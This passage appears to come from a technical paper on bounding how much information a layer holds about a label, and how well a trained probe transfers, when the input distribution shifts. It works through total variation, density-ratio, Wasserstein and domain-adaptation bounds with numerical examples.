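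The bound does not depend on the layer's dimension, which is important because other bounds do. *Wiretap and Gelfand-Pinsker Channels Analogy and its Applications* (2017) uses a bound on mutual information that grows with the logarithm of the number of values both variables can take. A layer with 4,096 coordinates of 16 bits each has up to 2^65,536 possible vectors, so at δ = 0.02 a bound of that type would allow a change of more than 2,600 bits in a quantity that cannot exceed 1 bit. *Continuity of quantum entropic quantities via almost convexity* (2022) gives bounds for quantum systems that depend only on the smaller of the two systems, which here would be the label.

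Alhejji and Smith assume that the conditioning variable can take only finitely many values. A computer stores each activation with a fixed number of bits, so real layers meet this condition.

The property must have finitely many values too. *Entropy Bounds for Discrete Random Variables via Maximal Coupling* (2012) points out that if there are infinitely many possible values, the total variation distance alone does not limit the difference in entropy. The same is true of mutual information. Suppose the layer and the property are both always zero under P. Under Q they are zero 99% of the time, and otherwise both equal the same random 1,000-bit number. The distance is about 0.01, but the mutual information rises from zero to about 10 bits, and longer numbers would raise it without limit.

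Reshef, Reshef and colleagues (2015) prove in *Measuring dependence powerfully and equitably* that mutual information between real-valued variables is discontinuous in this sense. They restore continuity by sorting both variables into the cells of a grid and dividing the information by the logarithm of the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. For a property such as a person's age, a researcher can get a usable bound by fixing a small number of age groups in advance.

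The total variation bound extends beyond covariate shift to cases where the label probabilities also change. The same formulas hold with δ replaced by the total variation distance between the joint distributions of input and label. That distance is at most δ plus the total variation distance between the old and new label probabilities, averaged over inputs drawn from Q.

If the exact value of H_P(Y|Z) is unknown, a probe's cross-entropy on P can replace it. The cross-entropy is never below H_P(Y|Z), so the guarantee for Q is still valid, though weaker.

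### The density ratio

Total variation distance measures how much probability has moved, but not whether the inputs that became more common were already likely under P. The density ratio Q(x)/P(x) reflects both. If this ratio is at most w for every input, then the average of any nonnegative quantity over Q is at most w times its average over P.

An elementary derivation turns this into a bound on information loss. On Q, the loss is the average of D(P(y|x)‖Q(y|z)), where z = f(x). Since Q(y|z) is the best forecast anyone can make from the layer on Q, replacing it with the old relation P(y|z) can only raise the average:

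I_Q(X;Y|Z) ≤ average over Q of D(P(y|x)‖P(y|z))

The divergence is never negative, so changing the average from Q to P costs at most a factor of w:

I_Q(X;Y|Z) ≤ w · I_P(X;Y|Z)

The argument for a frozen probe q is even shorter. Its information loss and readout mismatch add up to the average of D(P(y|x)‖q(y|z)), and neither the probe nor P(y|x) changes, so

(loss + mismatch) on Q ≤ w · (loss + mismatch) on P

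The factor applies to the sum, not to the mismatch alone. A perfectly fitted probe has no mismatch on P, but latent concept shift can introduce a mismatch on Q.

This bound requires the sum on P, which is the probe's cross-entropy minus H_P(Y|X), the uncertainty about the label that remains when the whole input is known. That uncertainty is zero if the input determines the label. If its value is unknown, one can use the cross-entropy instead, because it can also rise by at most a factor of w.

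If a layer loses no information about the label on P, the density-ratio bound guarantees that it loses none on Q, for any finite w. This is because every input in Q also occurs in P, and the layer distinguishes any two of those inputs with different label probabilities. The total variation bound still allows a loss of h(δ) in this case.

The two bounds can differ widely. Suppose half of the inputs in P are about sport and half about politics, and in Q the split is 75 to 25, so δ = 0.25 and w = 1.5. Suppose also that the input determines the label, the two labels are equally common in both P and Q, and the layer loses 0.081 bits of information about the label on P. The total variation bound then guarantees only 0.11 bits of that information on Q, while the density-ratio bound guarantees 0.88 bits.

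If one input in a thousand is of a kind that never occurred in P, the density ratio is infinite and gives no guarantee. But δ may be only 0.001, which limits the rise in H(Y|Z) to 0.011 bits.

*Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (2022) calls a uniform limit on the ratio a stringent condition and also studies a weaker one, a limit on the average of its square over P. Subtracting 1 from that average gives the chi-squared divergence between Q and P, written χ². For a frozen probe, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then gives

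increase in (loss + mismatch) ≤ √χ² · (standard deviation over P of D(P(y|x)‖q(y|z)))

Here a few inputs may have a very high density ratio if they are rare enough on Q, but the probe's errors on P must not vary too much from input to input.

*Specify Robust Causal Representation from Mixed Observations* (2023) also reweights training data to bound an error at deployment. This is the error in estimating the mutual information between label and representation in a new domain using only data from the old one. The bound involves the KL divergence between the two domains.

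### A mild shift

Suppose a layer has one on-off unit that splits the inputs into two equally common groups. The input determines the label, and nearly all inputs in each group share a label that differs between the groups. The exceptions make up 1% of each group under P and 3% under Q.

The total variation distance is δ = 0.02, because two inputs in a hundred have changed from regular cases to exceptions. The exceptions are three times as common as before, so w = 3. Both labels have probability one half throughout, so H(Y) = 1.

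On P the layer loses h(0.01) = 0.081 bits and contains 0.919. On Q it contains 1 − h(0.03) = 0.806 bits. A well-fitted probe from P still assigns a probability of 1% to exceptions, so its cross-entropy on Q is

0.97 × log₂(1/0.99) + 0.03 × log₂(1/0.01) = 0.213 bits

Its gain is therefore 0.787 bits, 0.019 less than the information in the layer. That difference is the readout mismatch.

Given only P, the size of the shift, and the knowledge that the labels are still balanced on Q, the total variation bound guarantees at least 1 − 0.081 − h(0.02) = 0.778 bits for the layer. The density-ratio bound guarantees at least 1 − 3 × 0.081 = 0.758 bits for both the layer and the frozen probe.

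δ alone guarantees nothing for a frozen probe, because its loss on a few new mistakes could be enormous. But this probe's loss always lies between 0.01 and 6.64 bits. *Continuity of Generalized Entropy and Statistical Learning* (Xu, 2020) uses the fact that the average of a quantity confined to an interval can change by at most δ times the interval's length. Here the average loss can change by at most 0.133 bits, which guarantees a gain of at least 0.787 bits. The layer must contain at least as much information as any probe gains, so this also improves the guarantee for the layer.

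| Known about the shift and the probe | Guaranteed information in the layer, in bits | Guaranteed gain of the frozen probe, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.02 | 0.778 | none |
| w = 3 | 0.758 | 0.758 |
| δ = 0.02 and the range of the probe's loss | 0.787 | 0.787 |
| χ² = 0.040 and the spread of the probe's loss on P | 0.787 | 0.787 |
| Actual value on Q | 0.806 | 0.787 |

The guarantees in the third and fourth rows exactly match the frozen probe's actual gain because this example has only two kinds of input, and the shift moves probability from the one with the lowest loss to the one with the highest. In a realistic case, some of the movement would be between inputs with similar losses, and the guarantees would be looser.

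The guarantee barely changes if the mix of labels on Q is unknown. The labels are balanced on P, so each must have a probability between 0.48 and 0.52 on Q. Their entropy is then at least 0.9988 bits, and the guarantee for the layer is 0.777 bits. The general formula 2h(δ) would guarantee only 0.636 bits.

The density ratio also limits how much the layer can improve. With P and Q exchanged, the largest ratio is 1.02, because regular inputs are slightly more common on P. The loss on Q is therefore at least 0.081/1.02 = 0.079 bits, and the layer can contain at most 0.921 bits. The total variation bound gives no upper limit below 1 bit here.

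The guarantees weaken quickly as the shift grows. If exceptions rose from 1% to 11%, the layer would contain 0.50 bits. The total variation bound would guarantee 0.45 bits, and the density-ratio bound only 0.11.

### Why it is not enough for activations to be close

Total variation distance doesn't account for how close two vectors are, so it could be 1, its maximum, even if every activation moved by only 0.001. Transport distances seem more natural because they measure how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The 2-Wasserstein distance, W₂, is the square root of the smallest possible average squared distance moved.

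Mutual information can change a lot even when the transport distance is small. Suppose true and false statements are equally common. Under P, the layer has the value 0 for both. Under Q, it has the value 0 for false statements and ε for true ones, where ε is above zero. The layer's information about truth rises from 0 bits under P to 1 bit under Q, yet the Wasserstein distance is only ε/√2, which can be arbitrarily small. Swapping P and Q shows that an equally small shift can also reduce the information from 1 bit to 0.

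Polyanskiy and Wu (2016), in *Wasserstein continuity of entropy and outer bounds for interference channels*, describe the same problem for differential entropy, the version of entropy for continuous variables. Rounding a continuous variable very finely barely changes its values, but the difference in differential entropy between the original and rounded variables is infinite. They prove that if the densities are smooth enough, the change in entropy is at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance, and that adding independent Gaussian noise makes the densities smooth enough.

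In the example, noise with a standard deviation of 10ε would reduce the layer's information about truth from 1 bit to about 0.002 bits, because it would hide the small gap between 0 and ε.

Goldfeld, Greenewald and colleagues (2022) sharpened the result in *k-Sliced Mutual Information*, proving that the difference in entropy is at most √J · W₂. Here J is the Fisher information of one of the distributions, which measures how steeply its density varies. For a layer with n coordinates and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in each, J is at most n/σ².

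To apply this to a label, write the information as the entropy of the noisy layer minus its average entropy within each label. Suppose each label is equally common under P and Q, and let W be the root-mean-square of the Wasserstein distances between the activations for each label. Applying the bound to both entropies gives, in bits,

|I_Q(Z+N;Y) − I_P(Z+N;Y)| ≤ 2.89 √n W/σ

Adding noise cannot create information about the label, so any minimum this guarantees for the noisy layer on Q also holds for the real layer. *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017) gives a related bound on the change in the information a noisy vector carries about the original vector. With noise of standard deviation 1, the change in nats is at most W₂ times the sum of the root-mean-square vector lengths under the two distributions.

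The bound is too weak to be useful for a whole layer of a language model. With 4,096 coordinates and σ = 0.1, it falls below 1 bit only if W is less than about 0.0005. By comparison, if each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, the vectors typically lie about 64 from their mean. For a single number, such as a linear probe's score, the same noise keeps the bound below 1 bit for W up to 0.035. But W must still be measured separately for each label's activations, which requires labelled examples from Q.

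Kolchinsky and colleagues suggest either noise or quantization (rounding) to keep the information between a continuous input and a layer finite. Both do that, but rounding is not a substitute for noise, because if a rounding threshold lies between 0 and ε, the two values stay distinct and the whole bit of information remains.

### Text from different domains

The best possible accuracy for a classifier telling inputs from P and Q apart in an equal mix of the two is (1+δ)/2. The general bound for two labels is uninformative once δ reaches 0.11, which corresponds to an accuracy of 55.5%. The bound is therefore useful only if even the best classifier can barely tell the old inputs from the new ones.

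Most changes of domain are much larger than that. A simple sentence about a city and a message from a user differ in length, vocabulary and punctuation, and a classifier can use all of these to tell them apart. Small differences also add up over a long text. Suppose one word makes up 1% of the words in P and 2% in Q, and writers choose each word independently. Then δ is 0.01 for a single word but about 0.8 for a text of 1,000 words, because counting that word identifies the text's source about 90% of the time.

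The density ratio grows even faster. In the same example, a text that consisted only of that word would be 2^1,000 times as likely under Q. Such a text would practically never occur, but a bound that uses w must still account for it. The chi-squared version gives rare texts less weight, but it also grows exponentially with length. Correcting for the shift with density ratios is also difficult. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) cites earlier work in which such corrections were fragile and had high variance even for seemingly minor shifts.

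If every deployment prompt begins with a system prompt that never occurred in the probe's training data, δ is 1 and w is infinite. The layer may still represent the property in exactly the same way, in which case the distance between the joint distributions of layer and label would be small, and the total variation bound would hold with that distance in place of δ. But measuring this distance requires labelled deployment data, and anyone with enough of that data can test the probe directly.

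When P and Q have no inputs in common, no proof can give a useful bound from δ alone. In the example with points in a square, a rule that was always right in training was always wrong at deployment. Other properties of the same points, such as whether they lie in the left half, would carry over perfectly. Both cases have δ = 1, so any guarantee requires an assumption about the layer or the property.

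## Do the bounds hold for what a probe can extract?

Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited computing power could learn from a layer, but most researchers use linear probes. Usable information, the amount that a chosen family of probes can extract, has similar bounds, provided that no probe in the family can have an arbitrarily large loss. Research on domain adaptation gives bounds on a probe's error rate that use unlabelled deployment data, but they contain a term that can't be estimated without labels.

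As before, δ is the total variation distance between the input distributions P and Q, under covariate shift.

### Why the loss must be bounded

Suppose a layer has a single unit. Under P, its value is −1 for false statements and +1 for true ones, and true and false statements are equally common. A linear probe can separate them with arbitrarily high confidence, so the linear usable information is 1 bit.

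Under Q, 1% of statements are a new kind of false statement that gives the unit a value of 101. The unit's value is −1 for the other false statements, which make up 50% of the total, and +1 for the true ones, which make up 49%. Its average is now exactly 1 both for all statements and for the true ones, so its value is uncorrelated with the label. The linear probe with the lowest loss therefore gives the unit zero weight, and the linear usable information drops from 1 bit to zero, although δ is only 0.01. Mutual information is still almost 1 bit, because the unit's value determines the label.

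The probe gives the unit no weight because its loss on a confident mistake grows in proportion to the unit's value, so a few extreme values can outweigh all the others. Clipping prevents this by requiring every probe in the family to give each label a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. A steep probe then loses 0.0145 bits on each ordinary statement and 6.64 bits on each new one. Its average loss under Q is 0.081 bits, so the usable information is at least 0.919 bits, compared with 0.986 under P.

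### A bound for clipped probes

Let B be the difference between the largest and the smallest loss, −log₂ q(y|z), that probes in the family can have. A frozen probe's average loss then changes by at most Bδ. The same limit holds for the best loss in the family:

1. Take the probe with the lowest loss on P. Its loss on Q is at most Bδ higher.
2. The best probe for Q does at least as well on Q, so the lowest loss on Q is at most Bδ above the lowest loss on P.
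3. Exchanging P and Q gives the same limit for a decrease.

The lowest loss without access to the layer also changes by at most Bδ, because the probes that ignore the layer are in the family too. Usable information is the difference between these two lowest losses, so

|I_V(Z→Y) on Q − I_V(Z→Y) on P| ≤ 2Bδ

If the mix of labels is the same on P and Q, the limit is Bδ.

With two labels and probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, B is log₂(0.99/0.01) = 6.63 bits. The table compares the resulting limits with those for mutual information.

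| | δ = 0.01 | δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in conditional entropy, at most h(δ) | 0.081 | 0.286 |
| Change in the family's best loss, at most Bδ | 0.066 | 0.331 |
| Change in mutual information, at most 2h(δ) | 0.162 | 0.573 |
| Change in usable information, at most 2Bδ | 0.133 | 0.663 |

Bδ is the smaller limit for shifts below about 0.027, because h(δ) rises steeply from zero, but h(δ) is smaller for larger shifts. The limit on usable information reaches 1 bit at δ = 0.075, and the limit on mutual information reaches it at δ = 0.11.

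Stronger clipping reduces B but also costs information on P. Consider a probe that is always right on P and always gives its answer a probability of 1−ε. Its loss on Q is at most

log₂(1/(1−ε)) + δ log₂((1−ε)/ε)

This bound is lowest at ε = δ, where it equals h(δ). For a shift of 0.05, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 0.346 bits with clipping at 0.01, 0.286 bits at 0.05, and 0.310 bits at 0.1. So for an accurate probe, a sensible clipping level is about the size of the expected shift.

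By the same argument, if the frozen probe was the best in its family on P, a new probe from that family can improve on it by at most 2Bδ on Q, or 0.133 bits at δ = 0.01. A larger improvement would mean that the shift is bigger than assumed or that the label probabilities have also changed.

These bounds apply to true averages, but the measurement on P is an estimate. Xu and colleagues' bound on the estimation error also requires bounded log probabilities. With probabilities clipped at 0.01, 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the part of their bound that does not depend on the family's complexity is already 0.36 bits, more than a shift of 0.01 could add.

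### Generalised entropy

The argument for clipped probes is a special case of a result by Xu, who uses a generalised entropy, defined as the lowest average loss that any action in a given set can achieve. If the action is a forecast and the loss is logarithmic, this is ordinary entropy. With squared error it is the variance, and with a loss of 1 for each wrong guess it is the probability that the most likely outcome does not occur. In probing, the action is the choice of a probe and the outcome is an activation vector together with its label, so the generalised entropy is the lowest average loss that any probe in the family can achieve.

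Xu's proof bounds the increase from P to Q using the range of the loss for only one action, the best one for P. A researcher who has already trained the best probe on P can therefore use the range of that probe's loss, which may be much smaller than the range for the whole family.

The result also applies to other ways of scoring probes. For error rates the range is 1, so the accuracy of a frozen probe and the best accuracy in the family each change by at most δ. If δ = 0.05, a probe that is 90% accurate on P is at least 85% accurate on Q. For a property on a scale from 0 to 10, with predictions on the same scale, the mean squared error changes by at most 100δ. Mutual information has no such guarantee for a property with infinitely many values.

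### Counting only the differences a probe can detect

Total variation distance counts every difference between P and Q, including those that make no difference to any probe in the family. Xu proves a tighter bound that replaces Bδ with

the largest change, over all probes in the family, in average loss between P and Q

This quantity is at most Bδ, and it can be zero even when δ is 1, for example if a new system prompt changes only coordinates of the layer that no probe in the family uses. Similarly, the squared error of a linear predictor depends only on the means, variances and covariances of the activations and the property. If P and Q agree on these, every linear predictor has the same squared error under both.

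A bound can also be based on how the distribution of a single probe's losses differs between P and Q. In Xu's example with Gaussian vectors, the ordinary bound grows with the square root of the number of coordinates, while the bound based on losses doesn't depend on that number. This difference matters for layers with thousands of coordinates.

Both refinements require labels from Q, because a probe's loss depends on the label. Domain adaptation theory avoids this requirement by replacing the unknown labels with the predictions of another classifier from the same family.

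### The Ben-David bound

The best-known result of this kind is by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to properties with two values and to error rates rather than bits. For any classifier g in a chosen family,

error of g on Q ≤ error of g on P + d/2 + λ

The divergence term, d/2, is the largest difference between P and Q in how often two classifiers from the family disagree. Measuring it requires only unlabelled inputs, because we can see whether two classifiers disagree without knowing which is right. The last term, λ, is the lowest joint error (error on P plus error on Q) that any single classifier in the family can reach.

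The proof compares g with that best single classifier, g*:

1. Wherever g is wrong on Q, either g* is wrong too or the two disagree. So the error of g on Q is at most the error of g* on Q plus their rate of disagreement on Q.
2. Their rate of disagreement on Q is at most d/2 above their rate on P.
3. Wherever they disagree on P, at least one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement on P is at most the sum of their errors on P.
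4. Adding these up gives the error of g on P, d/2, and the errors of g* on both distributions, which are λ.

*Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extended this approach to other losses that are symmetric and obey the triangle inequality. Log loss has neither property, so these bounds limit how far a probe's accuracy can fall but not how many bits the probe can lose.

*KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that λ is zero if the same labelling rule holds in both domains and belongs to the family. Under covariate shift, the rule that maps inputs to labels is the same in both domains, but the rule that maps the layer's activations to labels can differ, which is latent concept shift. Noisy labels also raise λ. If 5% of labels are random mistakes in both datasets, even the correct rule has an error of 0.05 on each, so λ is typically 0.1.

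### The bound in the review example

The earlier example with four kinds of review shows how much depends on λ. The layer records only the wording, and ironic reviews make up 10% of P, 50% of Q1 and 90% of Q2.

For the family of all classifiers that read the layer, the divergence between P and Q2 is zero, because half of the reviews have positive wording under every distribution and any two classifiers therefore disagree equally often on P and Q2. The frozen probe is wrong on 10% of P and 90% of Q2. The opposite rule is wrong on 90% of P and 10% of Q2, and a classifier that gives every review the same label is wrong on half of each. Every classifier's joint error, the sum of its two error rates, is therefore 1, so λ = 1.

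The bound can also use the family of all classifiers that read the whole review. That family includes the correct rule and the frozen probe, which uses only the wording.

| | Q1, layer only | Q1, whole review | Q2, layer only | Q2, whole review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe's error on P | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Divergence term, d/2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Joint error, λ | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
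| Upper bound on the probe's error | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Actual error | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

With classifiers that read the layer, one would expect an error of 0.1 on Q2 from everything that can be measured without deployment labels. The actual error is 0.9, and the entire increase is in λ, which can't be measured without those labels. With classifiers that read the whole review, λ is zero and the divergence term gives the exact answer. The layer removes the visible evidence of the shift, which was the share of ironic reviews, so the shift becomes a conflict between labels.

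Zhao and colleagues observe the same change in their example with inputs on a line, where λ is 0 on the original inputs and 1 after the representation merges them. They also replace λ with the average difference between the old and new label probabilities. For the layer in the review example, this difference is 0.4 for Q1 and 0.8 for Q2, so their bound gives the exact error in both cases. But the difference is no easier to measure than λ, because finding the new label probabilities also requires labelled data from Q.

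If we know the mix of labels at deployment, we can sometimes tell that no probe will be accurate on both P and Q. Suppose half of the statements are true on P and 90% are true on Q, while the activations have the same distribution on both. Any classifier then answers "true" equally often on P and Q, so its error rates on P and Q must add up to at least 0.4. Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound that also covers activations whose distributions differ somewhat. We can't detect the problem this way in the review example, because half of the customers are happy under every distribution.

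### Can the unmeasurable term be avoided?

Any method that has no labels from Q must assume something about them. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that covariate shift and a small divergence don't guarantee successful learning, and neither do covariate shift and a small λ.

In one of their examples, training points and deployment points alternate along a line, and all the training points have label 0 while all the deployment points have label 1. Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both sets. The family consists of threshold rules, which give label 1 to everything left of some point. With 1,000 points of each kind, any interval contains almost the same share of both, so the divergence term is 0.001. But a threshold rule with no errors on the training points is wrong on at least 99.9% of the deployment points, and λ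 is 0.999.

*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* similarly concludes that guarantees under covariate shift would require impractically large samples unless there is strong prior knowledge about the task.

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) replaces λ with an assumption that may be easier to judge. The method trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original classifier on P and disagree with it on Q as much as possible. The rise in disagreement from P to Q limits the rise in error, as long as the true labels don't conflict with the classifier more than the worst critic does. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this assumption is reasonable because nobody chose the true labels to make the classifier fail.

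For probes, the bound depends on what the critic can read. In the review example, a critic that reads only the layer finds no more disagreement with the probe on Q2 than on P. The method's assumption is false in this case, and it would give an upper bound of 0.1 when the true error is 0.9. A critic that reads the whole review can find the correct rule, which disagrees with the probe on 10% of P and 90% of Q2, so the bound becomes 0.9. This suggests giving the critic the input, or at least more than the layer being probed. But if the critic may be any function of a long text, it can agree with the probe on every training prompt and disagree on every deployment prompt, which makes the bound useless.

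The critic must also be well trained, because one that misses a real disagreement makes the upper bound too low. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) notes that the bound's accuracy depends critically on the estimate of the largest discrepancy.

### Are simpler probes safer under shift?

A smaller family can detect fewer differences between P and Q, so its divergence term is the same or lower. But λ may rise, and cannot fall, because there are fewer candidates for the best single classifier. If every classifier in the family gives a constant answer, the divergence is always zero and the probes extract no information.

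The example with the city unit and the "not" unit shows the trade-off. The frozen probe reads only the city unit, so it has no errors on P, where no sentence contains "not". If all four combinations of the units are equally common on Q, it is wrong on half of Q. The bound for this one probe depends on which family the analysis uses:

| Family of classifiers | Divergence term, d/2 | λ | Bound on the frozen probe's error |
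|---|---|---|---|
| Those that read only the city unit | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear classifiers on both units | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| All classifiers on both units | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The actual error is 0.5 in every row. The measurable terms add up to zero with the smallest family, which makes the probe look safe, and to the full 0.5 with the largest. Choosing a simpler family for the analysis therefore makes the shift harder to see without reducing the error it causes.

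A nonlinear probe trained on P could have any error on Q from 0 to 0.5, because P has no examples with "not" to learn from. A linear probe with no errors on P would have an error of 0.25 or 0.5 on Q. The worst case is the same for both, but only the nonlinear family contains a rule that works on all of Q.

A large λ does not prove that a simple probe will fail. Suppose the best linear probe for P is also the best for Q, with an error of 20% on each, and linear classifiers detect no difference between the two. The probe does as well on Q as on P, yet λ is 0.4, so the Ben-David bound allows an error of up to 60% on Q. The bound by Mansour and colleagues gives exactly 20%, because it replaces λ with the lowest error that the family can reach on Q and the rate at which the best classifiers for P and Q disagree. Like the Ben-David bound, it requires knowing the labels on Q.

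Simple probe families make usable information easier to estimate, but only on P. For transfer to Q, it is more useful to treat the probe family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, as Hewitt and colleagues do. If the property lies along one direction on both distributions, a linear probe is simple and correct, and λ is small. Researchers have tested whether this holds by comparing probe designs on language models.

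## When is a finding guaranteed to carry over?

A well-fitted probe is certain to work on new data, however large the shift, if two conditions hold. The layer must never map inputs with different label probabilities to the same activation vector, and every activation vector at deployment must also occur in training. Bounds based on the size of the shift don't require either condition, but they are useless for most changes of domain. Data from the training distribution P alone cannot confirm either condition, so any argument that a finding will transfer requires some knowledge of the deployment distribution Q.

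### Covariate shift can become concept shift inside the layer

Federici and colleagues measure the whole shift by how much an example from the pooled data reveals about its source, T. The chain rule gives

I(X,Y;T) = I(X;T) + I(Y;T|X)

The first term on the right is the amount of covariate shift and the second is the amount of concept shift. The same split applies to the layer:

I(Z,Y;T) = I(Z;T) + I(Y;T|Z)

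The last term is the latent concept shift, which can be positive even under pure covariate shift. There is a limit, because Z is a function of X and so I(Z,Y;T) cannot exceed I(X,Y;T), which equals I(X;T) when I(Y;T|X) is zero. Therefore

I(Y;T|Z) ≤ I(X;T) − I(Z;T)

Latent concept shift is at most the amount of covariate shift that is visible in the inputs but not in the layer.

In an equal mix of P and Q2 from the review example, a review carries 0.531 bits of information about whether it came from P or Q2, because nine out of ten ironic reviews come from Q2. The activations carry no information about the source, and the entire covariate shift becomes latent concept shift.

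The limit requires no labels, but it is rarely small for a linear probe's score. If the text always identifies its source, I(X;T) is 1 bit in an equal mix of two sources, while the score usually contains much less information about the source.

### From latent concept shift to the probe's error

Proposition 1 of Federici and colleagues concerns models that read the input, but the proof also works for probes that read the layer. Let α be the smaller of the shares of P and Q in the pool. Then for any single probe,

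mismatch on P + mismatch on Q ≥ I(Y;T|Z) / (1 − α)

With P and Q2 in equal shares, any probe's two mismatches must add up to at least 1.06 bits, and the frozen probe's add up to 2.54 bits. A probe trained on the pooled data would reach the minimum by always giving a probability of one half. That probe is useless on either distribution, so collecting data from both does not help here.

Proposition 2 is the split of the error into information loss and readout mismatch. Proposition 3 gives the guarantee: if latent concept shift is small and the probe fits well on P, its predictions are also close to the truth on Q. It measures closeness by the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS), the average KL divergence of two distributions from their midpoint, which lies between 0 and 1 bit. For any vector z that occurs under both P and Q,

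√JS(Q(y|z), q(y|z)) ≤ √(I(Y;T|Z=z) / 2α) + √(D(P(y|z)‖q(y|z)) / 2)

The proof uses the triangle inequality, which holds for the square root of this divergence. Measured by that square root, the distance from the truth on Q to the probe is at most the distance from the truth on Q to the truth on P plus the distance from the truth on P to the probe. Latent concept shift limits the first term of this sum, and the probe's error on P limits the second.

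The review example reaches this limit exactly. The probe has no error on P, so the right-hand side is √0.531. The divergence between a 90/10 split and a 10/90 split is 0.531 bits, so the left-hand side is also √0.531.

The paper defines α by the overall shares of the two distributions, but at a single vector the proof requires the shares among examples with that vector. Suppose 99% of the examples with some vector come from P and have label 0, and the rest come from Q and have label 1. The latent concept shift at that vector is only 0.081 bits, although a probe that is perfect on P is wrong on every Q example there. The inequality is false with α = 0.5 but holds with α = 0.01.

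A small Jensen-Shannon divergence guarantees a small readout mismatch only if the probe's probabilities are clipped. In the review example, the divergence is 0.531 bits and the mismatch is 2.536.

### Sufficiency and shared support

Proposition 3 does not cover vectors that never occur in training. Ruan, Dubois and Maddison (2022), in *Optimal Representations for Covariate Shift*, give conditions for a complete guarantee. They consider someone who trains a probe on one domain and may end up with any of the probes that are optimal there. The score of a representation is the loss of the worst of these probes on another domain, averaged over pairs of domains. Their main assumptions are:

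- Each input has a single best prediction, which is the same in every domain. For log loss this is covariate shift. For error rates, only the most likely label has to stay the same.
- The same set of best predictions occurs in every domain. With error rates, for example, each label must be the best answer to some input in each domain.
- Any domain can serve for training or for deployment.
- The probe can be any function, and there is unlimited training data.

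Under these assumptions, a representation Z has the best possible score exactly when it meets two conditions. The first is sufficiency, which means that the best prediction from Z on the pooled data is as good as the best prediction from the input X. The second is shared support, which means that the same vectors occur in every domain. When both hold, every probe that is optimal in training does as well at deployment as the best model given the whole input.

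Sufficiency on the pooled data is a stronger requirement than sufficiency on P and on Q separately. Under covariate shift, the chain rule gives

pooled information loss = latent concept shift + average information loss within P and Q

For the mix of P and Q2, the equation is 1 = 0.531 + 0.469 bits. For the earlier example with points in a square, it is 1 = 1 + 0, so the loss appears only in the pooled data.

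Both conditions are necessary. If the layer merges inputs with different best predictions, no probe can be right about all of them. If some vector occurs only at deployment, a probe can be optimal in training and still give any answer for that vector. Together the conditions are sufficient, because the training data then determine the best answer for every vector that can occur, and that answer is the same at deployment. When a finding only has to transfer from P to Q, it is enough that P covers all the vectors in Q.

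The review example fails the sufficiency condition, although both vectors occur under every distribution. In the example with the city unit and the "not" unit, the layer keeps everything relevant, but the support condition fails because the "not" unit is never on in training.

The density-ratio bound gives a similar guarantee when every deployment input also occurs in training. Ruan and colleagues set a weaker condition, requiring only that the layer's activation vectors recur. A new system prompt makes every input new, but both conditions can still hold if it leaves the layer's activations unchanged.

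In language models, a representation that meets one of the two conditions tends to fail the other. Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem implies that the full vector at the last token almost surely identifies the prompt and so satisfies sufficiency. But this also means that a new prompt produces a new vector, so support is not shared. A linear probe often gives old and new prompts similar scores, but it may give prompts with different labels the same score, so it may fail sufficiency.

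Ruan and colleagues expect that a restricted family of probes would allow a weaker support condition. For example, if the training vectors span the whole space, the correct log-odds on those vectors determine a linear probe everywhere else. But the guarantee then requires the same linear rule to be correct for the new vectors.

### Nothing is certain without information about deployment

Ruan and colleagues also prove that no method can choose a reliably useful representation from the training domain alone. If a representation chosen this way beats a constant one, which gives every input the same vector, on some deployment domain outside the training data, then it does worse than the constant one on infinitely many other domains.

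The proof constructs such a domain from a new input for which the probe's prediction differs from the most common training label. Almost all deployment examples are this input, and the common label is correct for it. This is consistent with covariate shift because the input never occurred in training and the training data did not determine its label. A probe on the constant representation always predicts the common label, so it is nearly always right, while the other probe is nearly always wrong.

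The theorem shows that there are domains where a finding fails to carry over, but not that they are common. If the property is whether a sum is correct, for example, arithmetic determines the label of a new input, so an adversary can't choose it. The theorem is a strong objection to claims that findings transfer without any assumptions, but it gives little reason to expect failure in a particular case.

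Ruan and colleagues tested how much deployment data helps on PACS, a collection of images in four visual styles. To approximate the worst probe that still fits the training style, they added deployment images with wrong labels to the probe's training data. The average log likelihood at deployment, where 0 is perfect, was −0.8 when the network had learned its representation from all four styles and −4.2 when its training had left out the deployment style.

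Ruan and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, with and without data from the deployment domain. Including those data raised accuracy only from 94.9% to 97.2% on PACS, but from 40.6% to 76.5% on photographs from wildlife cameras. They think CLIP's pretraining data probably didn't cover such photographs. Broad pretraining may therefore supply some of the necessary information about deployment, even when the probe's training data do not.

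### Training a layer to be stable

Developers without deployment data often have training data from several environments, such as different hospitals. They can train a network to predict the label while keeping some quantity small, in the hope that what is stable across these environments will stay stable elsewhere. With E for the environment, Federici and colleagues compare four criteria:

- The bottleneck criterion minimises I(X;Z), the information the layer keeps about its input.
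- Independence minimises I(E;Z), so that activations look alike in all environments.
- Sufficiency minimises I(Y;E|Z), so that activations have the same meaning in all environments. It is a condition on environments, unlike Ruan and colleagues' condition of the same name.
- Separation minimises I(E;Z|Y), so that activations look alike among examples with the same label.

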